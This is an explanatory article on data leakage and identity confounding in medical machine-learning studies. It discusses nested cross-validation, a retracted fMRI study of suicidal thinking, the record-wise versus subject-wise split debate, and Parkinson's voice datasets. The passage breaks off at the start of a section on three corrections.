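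The result applies to the procedure more than to any particular model, since the ten outer models may differ in their features and settings. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had a random forest choose 50 probes inside each of 15 training folds, and only 19 probes were chosen in at least half of the folds. To get a model for actual use, researchers run the whole procedure once more on all their subjects, which leaves none to test the final model on.

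Nesting also doesn't make a small study precise. The random forest with 50 probes had an average AUROC of 0.811, but the standard deviation across the 15 folds was 0.16. And nesting only corrects for choices made inside the inner loop. If researchers run nested cross-validation separately on ten network designs and report the best result, they are again using the test subjects to make a choice, and the reported score tends to be too high. To avoid this, they have to treat the design as one of the settings in step 3.

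### Simulations with nothing to find

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) measured these effects on random numbers in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*. Each simulated subject had 50 random features and a label unrelated to them, so no model could be more than 50 percent accurate on new subjects. The researchers ran feature selection, classifier tuning and testing 50 times at each sample size, from 20 to 1,000 subjects. They used two combinations of methods, one based on a support vector machine and a simpler one based on logistic regression.

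Selecting the features and settings on all the data before cross-validation gave an average accuracy well above 50 percent in small samples and still above 50 percent with 1,000 subjects. Nested cross-validation and a single split with untouched test data both gave about 50 percent at every sample size.

They then nested only one of the two choices at a time. When they nested the tuning but selected the features using all subjects, accuracy was significantly above 50 percent at every sample size. When they nested the feature selection but tuned using all subjects, accuracy was much closer to 50 percent. It was significantly above 50 percent at 56 percent of the sample sizes for the support vector machine and at only 2 percent for logistic regression, which is about what chance would produce.

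Feature selection was therefore the bigger problem here, but Vabalas and colleagues point out that their models relied heavily on it, and that tuning could matter more in models that don't. In a further test with 100 subjects, trying more combinations of settings increased the inflation for the support vector machine but not for logistic regression, probably because logistic regression's predictions changed less with its settings. Selecting from a larger set of features increased the inflation for both.

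In another simulation, the two groups did differ, by half a standard deviation in ten of the 50 features. The best possible rule for such data is 79 percent accurate. Under nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77 percent with around 700 subjects. Without nesting, accuracy was higher at every sample size, and with fewer than about 60 subjects it was often exactly 100 percent.

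Vabalas and colleagues also reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to recognise autism. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would chance combined with selective publication, and we can't tell them apart from the correlation alone.

### How much leakage matters in real brain scans

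Random data are the worst case, because the model has nothing real to learn. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced leakage into analyses of real brain scans from four studies of children and young people. For each person, they calculated how closely activity in each pair of 268 brain regions matched, which gave almost 36,000 features. To predict age, attention problems or the score on a reasoning test, they kept the 5 percent of features that correlated most strongly with that outcome and trained a linear model on them. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and true values, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one.

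The table shows the results for a dataset of 424 to 605 people, depending on the outcome. The first row gives the correlation without leakage, and the other rows show how much each kind of leakage changed it.

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Features selected on everyone | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Copies of a fifth of the subjects added | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
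| Relatives in both training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sex, head movement and similar factors corrected on everyone | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Feature leakage made a useless model of attention problems look moderately good but hardly affected the prediction of age. Many connections really change with age, so researchers select much the same ones with or without the test subjects. For attention problems, the highest-ranked connections were there mostly by chance. Sample size matters for a similar reason, and feature leakage had the least effect in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 children.

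Some mistakes made almost no difference. Correcting for differences between scanning sites using the whole dataset, instead of the training data alone, changed the correlation by at most 0.01. Splitting families between the training and test data had little effect because most participants had no relatives in the study, but it raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04 in a sample made up only of twins. Correcting for factors such as sex and head movement using the whole dataset made the models look worse than they were. Neither this correction nor the one for scanning sites uses the outcome being predicted, so these results fit the argument about variance, but they also show that a step that doesn't use labels can still distort a score.

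These small effects are less reassuring for a typical patient study. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect leakage through site correction to matter a lot if patients and controls come from different sites. The effects also varied more in small samples. When the researchers predicted reasoning scores in samples of 100 children from the largest dataset, splitting families between the training and test data changed the correlation by −0.34 to +0.25. With 400 children, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. They used linear models and did not test the effect of tuning on the test data. They think neural networks are probably more susceptible to leakage because they can memorise data.

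Feature leakage is not always obvious, even to the researchers doing it. Rosenblatt and colleagues give the example of researchers who find which brain networks differ between two groups and then build a model from those networks. If both steps use the same people, the test subjects have influenced the choice of features.

### The study of suicidal thinking

In 2017 Marcel Just of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that they could recognise people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans. They showed 30 words, such as "death" and "praise", to 17 people with such thoughts and 17 without while scanning their brains. In leave-one-out cross-validation, their classifier identified 31 of the 34 correctly, or 91 percent. The study made international headlines, but other researchers discussed it "in kind of a sense of disbelief" at a conference soon afterwards,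 according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023).

The classifier used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to ‘predict’ suicidal ideation*, traced these choices to a stepwise search, which repeatedly adds whichever word or region most improves the classification. They concluded that the search must have used all 34 people, including the one held out in each test. A stepwise search tries only a small fraction of the 593,775 ways to choose six words from 30, but with 34 people that can be enough to find a combination that works by chance.

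Verstynen and Kording reanalysed the data that Just's team had shared.

| Words and regions in the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original six words and five regions | 91% |
| The original words, all regions | 65% |
| All words, the original regions | 59% |
| All words, all regions | 41% |
| Words and regions from Verstynen and Kording's own stepwise search | 32% |

Only the version with all words and all regions was free of leakage. It classified 14 of 34 people correctly (41 percent), and coin flips would get 14 or fewer right about one time in five. The 65 and 59 percent results are weaker evidence, because accuracy would also fall if the original words and regions were truly informative and the classifier had to use all the others too. Verstynen and Kording didn't have the original code for the selection step, and their own search picked different features, so they could not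 show exactly how the original ones were chosen.

Just's team confirmed the problem while revising their reply to the critique, and they withdrew the paper in April 2023. In their *Retraction Note* (Just, Pan and colleagues, 2023), they explained that the accuracy was too high because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset".

The 2017 paper's apparent replication reused the same 17 controls, whose scans had already helped to select the words and regions. The classifier was 87 percent accurate in distinguishing these controls from another 21 people with suicidal thoughts.

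Verstynen wrote to the team in April 2020 and submitted the critique with Kording that summer, but the journal didn't publish it until 6 April 2023, the day of the retraction. Dukart and colleagues (2021) had already published another critique, in which they called strict nested cross-validation essential for this kind of work. One of them, Simon Eickhoff, told Retraction Watch that it would have been better to leave the retracted paper online together with the critiques.

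*Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same team, compared 89 people with suicidal thoughts and 65 without. The accuracy was about 57 to 61 percent, according to *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026). If these figures are the share of all participants classified correctly, they are hardly better than labelling everyone as suicidal, which would be right 58 percent of the time. Only words related to suicide distinguished the groups better than chance, whereas five of the six words selected in 2017 had come from the lists of positive and negative words.

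## How a model comes to recognise people instead of their disease

In the first study of suicidal thinking by Just's team, no person was in both the training and test data, and the leak came only from the choice of words and brain regions. Many other studies have dozens or hundreds of records per person and split those records at random between training and test data. The training data then contain labelled records from nearly everyone in the test data, so a model can score well by recognising people, without learning anything about the disease.

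1. A person's records resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, because voices, skulls and habits of movement differ from person to person and change slowly.
2. During training, the model learns which combinations of features go with which label. When there are few people, a given combination often occurs in only one of them, and that person's diagnosis is the same in every record.
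3. In the test, another record from the same person has nearly the same features, so the model gives it the same label, which is correct.

In identity confounding, a model learns to recognise people instead of their disease, even though it receives no names or ID numbers and nobody trains it to do so. Telling a few dozen people apart lowers the loss just as well as detecting the disease, and it is usually much easier.

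### Four people and their walking speeds

Saeb and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary people, each of whom always walks at their own constant speed. A model has to tell from the speed who has Parkinson's disease.

| Walking speed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 0.2 metres per second | Parkinson's disease |
| 0.4 metres per second | Healthy |
| 0.6 metres per second | Parkinson's disease |
| 1.0 metres per second | Healthy |

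Suppose researchers measure each of the four people ten times and split the 40 records at random into training and test sets. When the model labels a test record from the person who walks at 0.4 metres per second, the training data contain other records at exactly that speed, all labelled healthy, and no patient walks at that speed. The model can recognise the other three people by their speeds in the same way, so it is 100 percent accurate.

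In a subject-wise split, the model has to diagnose each person from what they have in common with the other three. Suppose it learns a cutoff for walking speed and diagnoses everyone below it as a patient. With the healthy person at 0.4 held out, the training data contain patients at 0.2 and 0.6 and a healthy person at 1.0. The cutoff is therefore between 0.6 and 1.0, and the model wrongly diagnoses the healthy person as a patient. With the patient at 0.6 held out, the cutoff is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the model misses the patient. The model correctly classifies only the slowest person, who is a patient, and the fastest, who is healthy, so Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy at roughly 50 percent.

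The exact accuracy depends on the model. One that copies the diagnosis of the most similar training record would also be 100 percent accurate in the record-wise split, but it would get all four people wrong in the subject-wise split, because each person's closest neighbour has the opposite diagnosis. A model limited to a single cutoff could not reach 100 percent even with the leak, because no cutoff classifies more than three of the four people correctly. The model has to be flexible enough to give each speed its own label, which decision trees and deep networks can easily do.

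Walking speed has at least some connection with Parkinson's disease, but the leak can occur even with features that have none. Saeb and colleagues pointed out in the paper by Little and colleagues that, in a small enough group, a record-wise split would make it possible to diagnose the disease from the length of people's noses.

### A simulation with adjustable differences between people

To find out when the two ways of splitting give different results, Saeb and colleagues generated artificial data. The value of feature *n* in record *r* of subject *s* was

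*y*(*s*, *r*, *n*) = *a* × β(*s*) + *b* × *u*(*s*, *n*) + *c* × *v*(*s*, *r*, *n*) + *d* × ε(*n*)

The four terms are as follows.

- *a* × β(*s*) is the effect of the disease. β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. With *a* set to 0.5, every feature is on average 1 higher in patients.
- *b* × *u*(*s*, *n*) is the difference between people. The computer draws *u* at random once for each person and feature, so it is the same in all of that person's records.
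- *c* × *v*(*s*, *r*, *n*) is the variation within a person. The computer draws a new *v* for every record.
- *d* × ε(*n*) is background noise, with *d* set to 0.1. As the formula is written, it shifts a feature by the same amount for everyone, so it can't help to separate people or diagnoses.

Both *u* and *v* have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so *b* and *c* determine how large the two kinds of variation are. Each record had ten features. If, for example, *b* is 2 and *c* is 0.5, the squared distance between two records, summed over the ten features, averages 5 for records from the same person, 85 for records from two people with the same diagnosis, and 95 for records from a patient and a healthy person. The records most similar to a test record are therefore nearly always from the same person, and the disease makes only a small difference to the distances.

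Saeb and colleagues simulated groups of 4 to 32 people, half of them patients, with 100 records each, and varied *b* and *c* from 0 to 2. They trained random forests on half of the data and tested them on the other half, splitting the data either by record or by subject. They also tested every model on ten newly simulated people to find its true error.

When *b* and *c* were both small, the disease effect dominated, and the subject-wise and record-wise splits both gave low errors. Raising *c* made the records noisier and increased the error, especially in the subject-wise split. When only *b* was raised and there were few subjects, the subject-wise error rose sharply, but the record-wise error did not, because the record-wise training data already contained each person's own value of *u*. With more subjects, the record-wise error also rose but stayed below the subject-wise error.

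The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, measured on the ten new people, and followed it as the number of subjects changed. The record-wise estimate was far too low. Saeb and colleagues chose this model of the data themselves, so it can't show how much real people differ, but it does show that ordinary differences between people are enough to produce the gap.

The gap may not always be large. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) simulated clustered data, where each cluster could be one person's records, and found that ignoring the clusters made scores only slightly too optimistic. The effect could be stronger when some features had identical values throughout a cluster, as each person's walking speed does in the example. Earlier studies, however, had consistently found strong over-optimism.

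### Movements recorded with a phone

Saeb and colleagues also compared the two methods on real recordings. Thirty people had carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up or down stairs. The dataset had 10,299 records, each with 561 features computed from 2.56 seconds of data from the phone's motion sensors. They trained a random forest to recognise the activity.

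With a subject-wise split, the error was 27 percent when the researchers trained on one person and tested on another. With all 30 people, it fell to 9 percent in two-fold cross-validation and about 7 percent when they held out one person at a time. With a record-wise split, the error was about 2 percent even with two people, and adding more people made no significant difference.

All 30 people in this test performed all the activities, so recognising a person would not reveal the label. The model could only benefit from training on how that particular person walks or sits. The test therefore shows that sharing subjects between the training and test data lowers the error even when identity alone does not predict the label. When each person has only one label, as in a diagnosis, identity confounding can lower the error further, because the model can recognise a person and give the label it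 learned for them.

### Why the gap is widest with few subjects

In a larger group, more people have similar features, so individuals are harder to recognise and the record-wise score tends to fall. The model also has more examples of what patients have in common, so the subject-wise score tends to rise. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, the two scores gradually moved closer together as the group grew.

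In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) studied 40 children, 20 of them with autism. Each child reached for a bottle 40 times, and a model predicted from the hand movement whether the child had autism. The two groups had similar ages, heights and IQ scores.

| Children in the training data | Accuracy, record-wise | Accuracy, subject-wise |
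|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | No better than guessing |
| 10 | 100% | No better than guessing |
| 20 | 100% | 61% |
| 39 | 100% | 75% |

A model that can diagnose autism perfectly after seeing four children is not credible. A model trained to recognise which child had made a movement was also 100 percent accurate. The gap between the record-wise and subject-wise scores narrowed only because the subject-wise score rose. The record-wise score stayed at 100 percent, so 40 children were still too few to make recognition difficult.

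Cavallo and colleagues then showed that recognising people can make the model itself worse, as well as inflating its score. They tested each model on a child it had not trained on, but chose its settings with a record-wise split of the other children's data. Accuracy was 58 percent, not significantly better than guessing, compared with 75 percent when they chose the settings with a subject-wise split. The record-wise split had favoured settings that were good for recognising individual children but no help with a new child. A record-wise split inside the training data can therefore make a model less accurate even when the final test is sound.

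### Diagnosing depression from identity alone

In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (September 2026), Ugail, Wirt and Howard measured how much of an EEG recording is specific to the person. They cut recordings into two-second segments and computed the signal strength in five frequency bands at each electrode, each band's share of the total, and the differences between the left and right sides of the head. Many diagnostic studies use similar features.

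One dataset had 15 people who came for four sessions over 199 days. On average, differences between people accounted for 70 percent of a feature's variance, variation between segments for 27 percent, and changes between sessions for only 2 percent. In a second dataset, of 103 people with 14 recordings each, differences between people accounted for 81 percent and variation between segments for 16 percent. In the formula by Saeb and colleagues, *b* would be about 1.6 times as large as *c* in the first dataset and 2.2 times as large in the second.

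These differences last. A model trained to recognise the 15 people from their first-day recordings matched 75 percent of segments from day 200 to the right person, compared with 7 percent for guessing. Testing a model on new recordings of the same patients, made months later, would therefore not solve the problem.

For the diagnosis itself, Ugail and colleagues used recordings of 33 people with major depression and 30 without. They first trained a logistic regression on the diagnoses with both kinds of split. Then they trained a model to recognise the 63 people, without access to the diagnoses. For each test segment, this model estimated the probability that the segment came from each person. The researchers then used the known diagnoses to convert these estimates into a probability of depression.

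| Model | AUROC over segments | AUROC over people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on diagnoses, record-wise split | 0.9996 | 1.000 |
| Trained on diagnoses, subject-wise split | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| Trained only to recognise people | Not reported | 1.000 |

A model that had learned nothing about depression thus separated the depressed people from the others perfectly, and it could do so without recognising every segment. In a similar test on this dataset, a model identified the right person for 94 percent of segments. If its mistakes were random, about half of the people it wrongly identified would still have the same diagnosis as the right person, so about 97 percent of segments would get the correct diagnosis. Averaging the predictions over all of a person's segments removes most of the remaining errors.

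However, the subject-wise score is also high. The model had not trained on anyone in the test data, so the features must contain some difference between the groups that recurs in new people, whether it comes from depression or another factor. The record-wise split inflated the AUROC over people by only 0.041 because the subject-wise score was already close to the maximum.

The experiment shows that identity is enough for a perfect score. It doesn't show how much the model trained on diagnoses relied on identity, since that model could have used both identity and signs of disease. Ugail and colleagues also kept every segment, including those with artefacts, so part of what identifies a person may come from the recording, such as how the electrodes fitted, and not from the brain.

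The record-wise score also looked more reliable than the subject-wise score, which is the correct one. Over ten random splits, its standard deviation across segments was 0.0004, compared with 0.045 for the subject-wise score. The record-wise score hardly varies because the model can easily recognise 63 people it saw in training, whichever segments are in the test data.

A second 2026 study, *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung), examined three foundation models, which are large networks trained on thousands of hours of unlabelled EEG and then adapted to a particular task. Other researchers had used such a model to recognise chronic stress in 70 recordings of 17 people. With the same people in the training and test data, they reached a balanced accuracy of 90 percent in the best of four random splits and 67 percent in the worst. When Lin and colleagues made sure that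 no person appeared in both sets, the three models scored between 43 and 50 percent, no better than guessing. Fourteen of the 17 people had the same label in all their recordings, so a model could label most of the data correctly by recognising the person.

The networks still represented identity after pre-training on other people's EEG. Lin and colleagues tested the three models on four datasets, and in all 12 combinations the share of variance due to identity was at least 13 times what random numbers would give. Fine-tuning, which adapts the whole network to the task, raised this share in every combination by 10 to 63 percentage points, with the largest increase in the stress data.

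The networks recognised people partly by the smooth decline in EEG signal strength from low to high frequencies, which differs from person to person. Removing this decline from the recordings reduced recognition by 9 to 19 percentage points in two of the three models but had no measurable effect in the third. The researchers also used a mathematical method to remove most of the identity information from the networks' output. When the same people had been recorded in two states, such as resting and doing mental arithmetic, this made the states easier to tell apart, which suggests that identity information can also hide the signal researchers are looking for.

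### Max Little's objection

Max Little of Aston University, who reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, accepted that models can learn to recognise people. But in Little and colleagues, he disputed that a subject-wise split is the remedy. He starts from the standard theory of cross-validation, which assumes that records are independent (no record helps to predict another) and identically distributed (all come from the same probability distribution).

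Little proposed that medical data may satisfy this assumption even when each person's records form a cluster. The data would do so under a mixture model, in which every record is produced by choosing a person at random and then drawing a record from that person's own distribution. Each record would depend on who was chosen, but not on the other records. If researchers then divided the records at random, the training and test data would be independent and have the same distribution, so a record-wise split would meet the requirements of the theory.

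When each person's data has its own distribution, a subject-wise split puts some people's distributions in the training data and other people's in the test data, so the two parts are no longer identically distributed. The Parkinson's voice recordings fit this description, with low serial correlation and large differences between people.

Little concluded that a subject-wise score can be too low. If an important part of the link between features and disease occurs only in the person held out, the model cannot learn it and underfits, meaning that it misses real patterns. A large gap between the two scores might then arise because the subject-wise score is too low rather than because the record-wise score is too high. Saeb and colleagues had compared scores without directly testing whether the assumptions held in published studies, so Little thought they could not rule this out.

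Little also had two practical objections. Scores from holding out one person at a time vary greatly when there are few people and they differ from one another, and a subject-wise split doesn't remove other confounders. If all the healthy subjects are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of the disease, and readers may trust the result because the researchers followed the recommended procedure. Little suggested trying both splits and, if the results disagree, looking for the confounder and removing it.

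### The replies

Saeb and colleagues repeated their rule that the test should match the use, which for a diagnosis means testing on new people. If researchers recruit their subjects at random from the population, the people they hold out are no different from future patients. Saeb and colleagues added that they would like to bet against the shares of any company built on record-wise results. They conceded that even a test on new people can overestimate accuracy in a small study, whereas Little had worried about underestimates, because the developers have seen all the subjects and may choose settings that suit them.

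Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, took a position between the two. He wrote the outcome as *y* = *f*(*X*, *Z*) + *e*, where *X* is the data, *Z* is the confounder (here the subject's identity), and *e* is noise. The expected error depends on how researchers treat *Z*. For a diagnosis, they need the average error over people in general, so all of a person's records have to be in either the training set or the test set. For a forecast about someone whose past is known, they need the error given that person's identity, so both sets should include records from that person.

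Varoquaux agreed with Little that changing the split can lead to underfitting, and that it only measures a confounder's effect and does not remove it. He also advised against holding out one person at a time. Test sets of 10 to 20 percent of the data, with many different splits, give a more stable result.

### Which points stand

Two years later, Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) proved in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the error if the test records have the same statistical relation to the training records as future records will have. They ignored the small effect of training on slightly less data, and their result doesn't require the records to be independent. Little was therefore right that clustered data do not automatically rule out a record-wise split, and Rabinowicz and Rosset cite his exchange with Saeb and colleagues on this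 point. But a record-wise split meets the theorem's condition only if the future records come from the same people, not from new patients.

When the condition fails, the size of the bias depends on how closely the predictions follow the outcomes. For squared error, Rabinowicz and Rosset's formula leads to

true error − estimated error = 2 × (covariance in cross-validation − covariance in use)

where each covariance is between the model's predictions and the outcomes. In a record-wise split, the predictions follow the outcomes partly because the model already has information about the person. With a new person that part disappears, so the estimated error is too low. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended the theorem to every measure of error and derived similar formulas for common measures of classification error.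 They also showed how to estimate the bias for deep networks. Both versions of the formula assume that the features themselves don't cluster by person, which is untrue of EEG and voice data, but the theorem doesn't need this assumption.

The theorem also shows where Little's mixture model goes wrong. The model treats every record as coming from a new person chosen from the whole population, but if researchers worked that way, they would hardly ever record anyone twice. In practice they choose a few dozen people once and record each of them many times. The records are then independent draws only from a mixture of those few dozen people, so a record-wise split correctly estimates how well a trained model will do on more records of the same people. Diagnostic studies usually need to estimate how well it will do on new people.

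The training and test distributions differ in a subject-wise split, but a doctor using the model would face the same difference, because the next patient will also have a voice unlike any in the training data. A subject-wise test requires the two sets to be identically distributed only in the sense that, over many randomly chosen people, both come from the same population.

In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues tested Little's model. They simulated 20 people, 13 labelled as patients and seven as controls, with 10 to 20 records each. Every record was an independent draw around the person's own average, and the labels had no relation to the data. No model could do better than an AUROC of 0.5 on new people, but a random forest scored 0.89 with a record-wise split. Independence between a person's records therefore does not prevent identity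 confounding. It also occurred in another simulation, where people had the same average and differed only in how much their records varied.

A model trained on few subjects often underfits, meaning it fails to learn what patients have in common. This is why the subject-wise score rose with more children in the study by Cavallo and colleagues. Such a model is bad at diagnosing new people, and the subject-wise score correctly reflects this. The score is too low only as an estimate for a later model trained on more people. That bias is largest when researchers hold out half of the subjects and small when they hold out a few at a time. In the activity test by Saeb and colleagues, it raised the error from about 7 percent to 9 percent.

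Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi, in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques*, found that even subject-wise cross-validation overestimated accuracy on new people. Little's explanation predicts the opposite: if underfitting caused most of the gap between record-wise and subject-wise scores, models would do better on new people than their subject-wise scores suggest. The study used smartphone voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. The researchers set aside a third of the data, keeping each person's recordings together, and used cross-validation on the rest. For a support vector machine, record-wise cross-validation gave an accuracy of about 74 percent and subject-wise cross-validation about 63 percent. Accuracy on the people set aside was about 20 points below the record-wise figure and 10 points below the subject-wise figure. For a random forest, the differences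 were more than 25 points and about 3 points.

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) shuffled the diagnoses between people and also concluded that underfitting alone could not explain the gap. They found some underfitting, which more subjects would reduce.

Little is still right that subject-wise scores vary a lot in small groups, and that splitting by subject doesn't correct for differences in age or equipment. Comparing the two splits is also useful, as long as researchers report the subject-wise score as the accuracy on new patients. This is now the standard view in EEG research. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) calls random splits of pooled segments "fundamentally flawed" for clinical use.

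### Forecasting one person's future

A model that follows a known patient, like the seizure detector trained on its wearer's own EEG, can legitimately have that patient in both the training and the test data. But a random split would still be wrong for a forecast. Suppose an app records a patient's voice several times a day and predicts whether symptoms will be severe the next day. With a random split, the model could be tested on its prediction for Wednesday after training on labelled records from Thursday and Friday, which would not exist yet in real use. If severe symptoms usually last several days, the model could infer Wednesday's severity from the days on either side. As Saeb and colleagues put it in their reply to Little, the model would be using future knowledge of the person's disease.

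A random split may also put other recordings from Wednesday itself in the training data. These share whatever was special about that day, such as a cold or a noisy room. Yuval and Rosset describe such data with one random effect for each person and another for each day. When a model predicts a known person's outcome on a new day, only the person's effect carries over from the training data. To imitate this, researchers have to train on records up to a certain date and test on whole days after it.

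*Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* recommends an ordinary random split for new observations from clusters that are already in the training data. This split is correct if the new records could come from any time in the period the training data cover, but not for a forecast. For example, it suits a doctor who has labelled half of a long recording and wants the model to label the rest.

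A forecasting model can score well with little skill even when the data are correctly split by time. If a patient's state changes on only one day in 20, repeating the previous day's label is 95 percent accurate. Researchers therefore need to compare the model with this simple rule and check how often the model predicts the changes.

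## Repeated voice and movement recordings in Parkinson's disease studies

Many studies of Parkinson's disease record a few people many times, because a patient can hold a vowel or walk down a corridor in seconds, while finding another patient can take weeks. *Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?* (Ge, Lueck and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 90 percent of patients have some vocal impairment, which may be one of the earliest signs of the disease. There is therefore good reason to expect a real signal in such data, but it is difficult to separate from the sound of particular people's voices.

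### The public voice dataset

Much of the voice research uses the Parkinsons Data Set, released in 2008. Max Little, who later defended record-wise splits, created it with the National Centre for Voice and Speech in Denver. Each person held the vowel "aaah" several times, and software reduced each recording to 22 numbers, such as the average pitch, small irregularities in pitch and loudness, and the amount of noise in the voice. There are 195 recordings, about six per person, and only eight of the people are healthy. Ge and colleagues count 31 people, while Datta and Miranda Soberanis, who recovered each speaker's code from the names of the recordings, count 32. Anyone who uses the data can use these codes to split it by subject.

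Researchers had cited the dataset about 900 times by the end of 2021. A November 2025 systematic review, *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches*, found 29 voice datasets in studies from the previous five years, and this dataset was among the most reused. *An interpretable and balanced machine learning framework for Parkinson's disease prediction*, from October 2025, still uses it.

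Patients made 147 of the 195 recordings, so a program that labels every recording "Parkinson's" is 75 percent accurate. Ge and colleagues list 18 published accuracies for this task, many of them from this dataset, and nine are 97 percent or higher. Abiyev and Abizade (2016), in *Diagnosing Parkinson's Diseases Using Fuzzy Neural System*, report 100 percent in ten-fold cross-validation. The dataset includes only eight healthy people, so ten folds split by person could not each contain one, and the folds probably consisted of shuffled recordings.

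Two other models on Ge and colleagues' list reached 99.1 and 99 percent. The tests used repeated ten-fold cross-validation and repeated splits with 70 percent of the recordings for training, and both allowed the same person's recordings into the training and test data. The 99.1 percent model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each recording the label of the most similar recordings in the training data. When those include other recordings of the same person, the method comes close to recognising speakers directly.

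### What the split alone is worth

In November 2026, Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured how much of a score on this dataset depends on the split. They trained an elastic net on the 22 features in five-fold cross-validation, with extra weight on the rarer healthy recordings, and repeated this ten times with reshuffled folds. They ran the whole procedure twice, changing only whether all of a person's recordings had to be in the same fold.

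| AUROC over recordings | Record-wise | Subject-wise | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test predictions pooled | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.200 (0.087 to 0.330) |
| Average over folds | 0.899 | 0.723 | 0.175 (−0.021 to 0.371) |

The pooled figures are more reliable. With eight healthy people split across five folds, the AUROC for a subject-wise test fold often depends on only one or two healthy voices. Pooling combines the predictions from all the folds before calculating the AUROC. The researchers calculated the interval for the pooled difference by resampling whole people with replacement and recalculating the difference, 2,000 times. The interval for the fold averages, which uses the Nadeau-Bengio correction, just includes zero, but the estimated difference is about the same size.

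The same paper also reports a smaller drop, from 0.892 to 0.780, but the two tests differed in the share of data used for training and in the weighting, as well as in the split. The comparison also used only one division of the people into folds. The researchers found that GroupKFold, a function in the popular software library scikit-learn, assigns people to folds by how many recordings they have, so shuffling the data first doesn't change who is tested together. A researcher who shuffles the data and repeats the test ten times may therefore be using the same division each time. Even the order in which the program handled people with equal numbers of recordings moved the score between 0.76 and 0.81.

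A random forest scored 0.829 on that single division, still below 0.892. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the gap comes from the split, not from using too simple a model. The experiment in the table is better evidence for this than the random forest result, because they don't report the forest's record-wise score. That score might have been well above 0.892, since a more flexible model can recognise speakers more easily.

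They describe the published voice results as "inflated rather than spurious". That may well be right, but this dataset is too small to provide much evidence for it. If each of the 24 patients and eight controls counts once, the standard error of the 0.693 AUROC is about 0.10 by the usual formula, and a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.5, which is guessing, to about 0.9.

### Predicting severity from recordings made at home

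Datta and Miranda Soberanis made the same comparison on a public telemonitoring dataset. Everyone in it has Parkinson's disease, and the model predicts how severe it is. According to *Uncertainty-aware personalized estimation of Parkinson's disease severity from longitudinal speech*, researchers at six US medical centres recruited 52 recently diagnosed patients and kept the 42 who had made enough recordings. For six months, the patients recorded themselves at home every week, holding "aaah" six times per session, and took no medication for the disease. Doctors scored their symptoms on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS) only at the start, after three months and after six months.

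The dataset's creators interpolated the scores between visits. The version that Datta and Miranda Soberanis used has 5,875 recordings, about 140 per patient, and each patient's score changes slowly from one recording to the next. Anything that identifies the patient therefore also provides a lot of information about the score.

The measure of success was

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when always predicting the mean)

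which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than the mean, and negative for a worse one.

An elastic net had an *R*² of 0.105 with a record-wise split, which looks like a small but real ability to predict the score, and −0.037 with a subject-wise split. Pooled over five random divisions of the patients, the difference was 0.171 (95 percent interval 0.138 to 0.225). The subject-wise predictions were off by 9.12 points on average, slightly worse than the 8.91 points from ignoring the voice and predicting the average score of the training patients. A more flexible model, a random forest, did much worse, with an *R*² of −0.483.

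The model used each patient's age and sex as well as 16 acoustic features. When the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions, age scored highest at 0.805, and the strongest voice measure scored 0.453. Age hardly changes over six months, so it can only help tell patients apart, not show whether a patient is getting worse. Datta and Miranda Soberanis infer that the record-wise model had largely learned to identify individual patients.

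A linear model like the elastic net can't store a separate score for every age, as a decision tree can. It can only fit a slope, such as two more points for every ten years. But among only 42 people, age and each of the voice measures will correlate with severity to some degree by chance. In a record-wise split, the test recordings come from the same 42 people, so fitting these chance correlations improves the test score, even though they do not recur in new patients. This would also explain why the record-wise *R*² was as low as 0.105. The explanation is partly conjecture, because the contributions were calculated for the subject-wise model, and Datta and Miranda Soberanis leave a closer study of age to future work.

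The result applies only to patients who were not in the training data. The experiment did not test whether the voice reveals changes within one known patient, which telemonitoring would usually require.

### Three sources of inflation, removed one at a time

Ge and colleagues rebuilt three published models: the nearest-neighbour classifier (reported accuracy 99.1 percent), a support vector machine (99 percent) and a neural network (93.8 percent). They tested the models on the 195 recordings and on data from mPower, a study in which people recorded themselves with a smartphone app. After cleaning, the mPower data had about 59,000 recordings.

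They first ran the models on the unchanged data and then made three corrections, each on top of the last.

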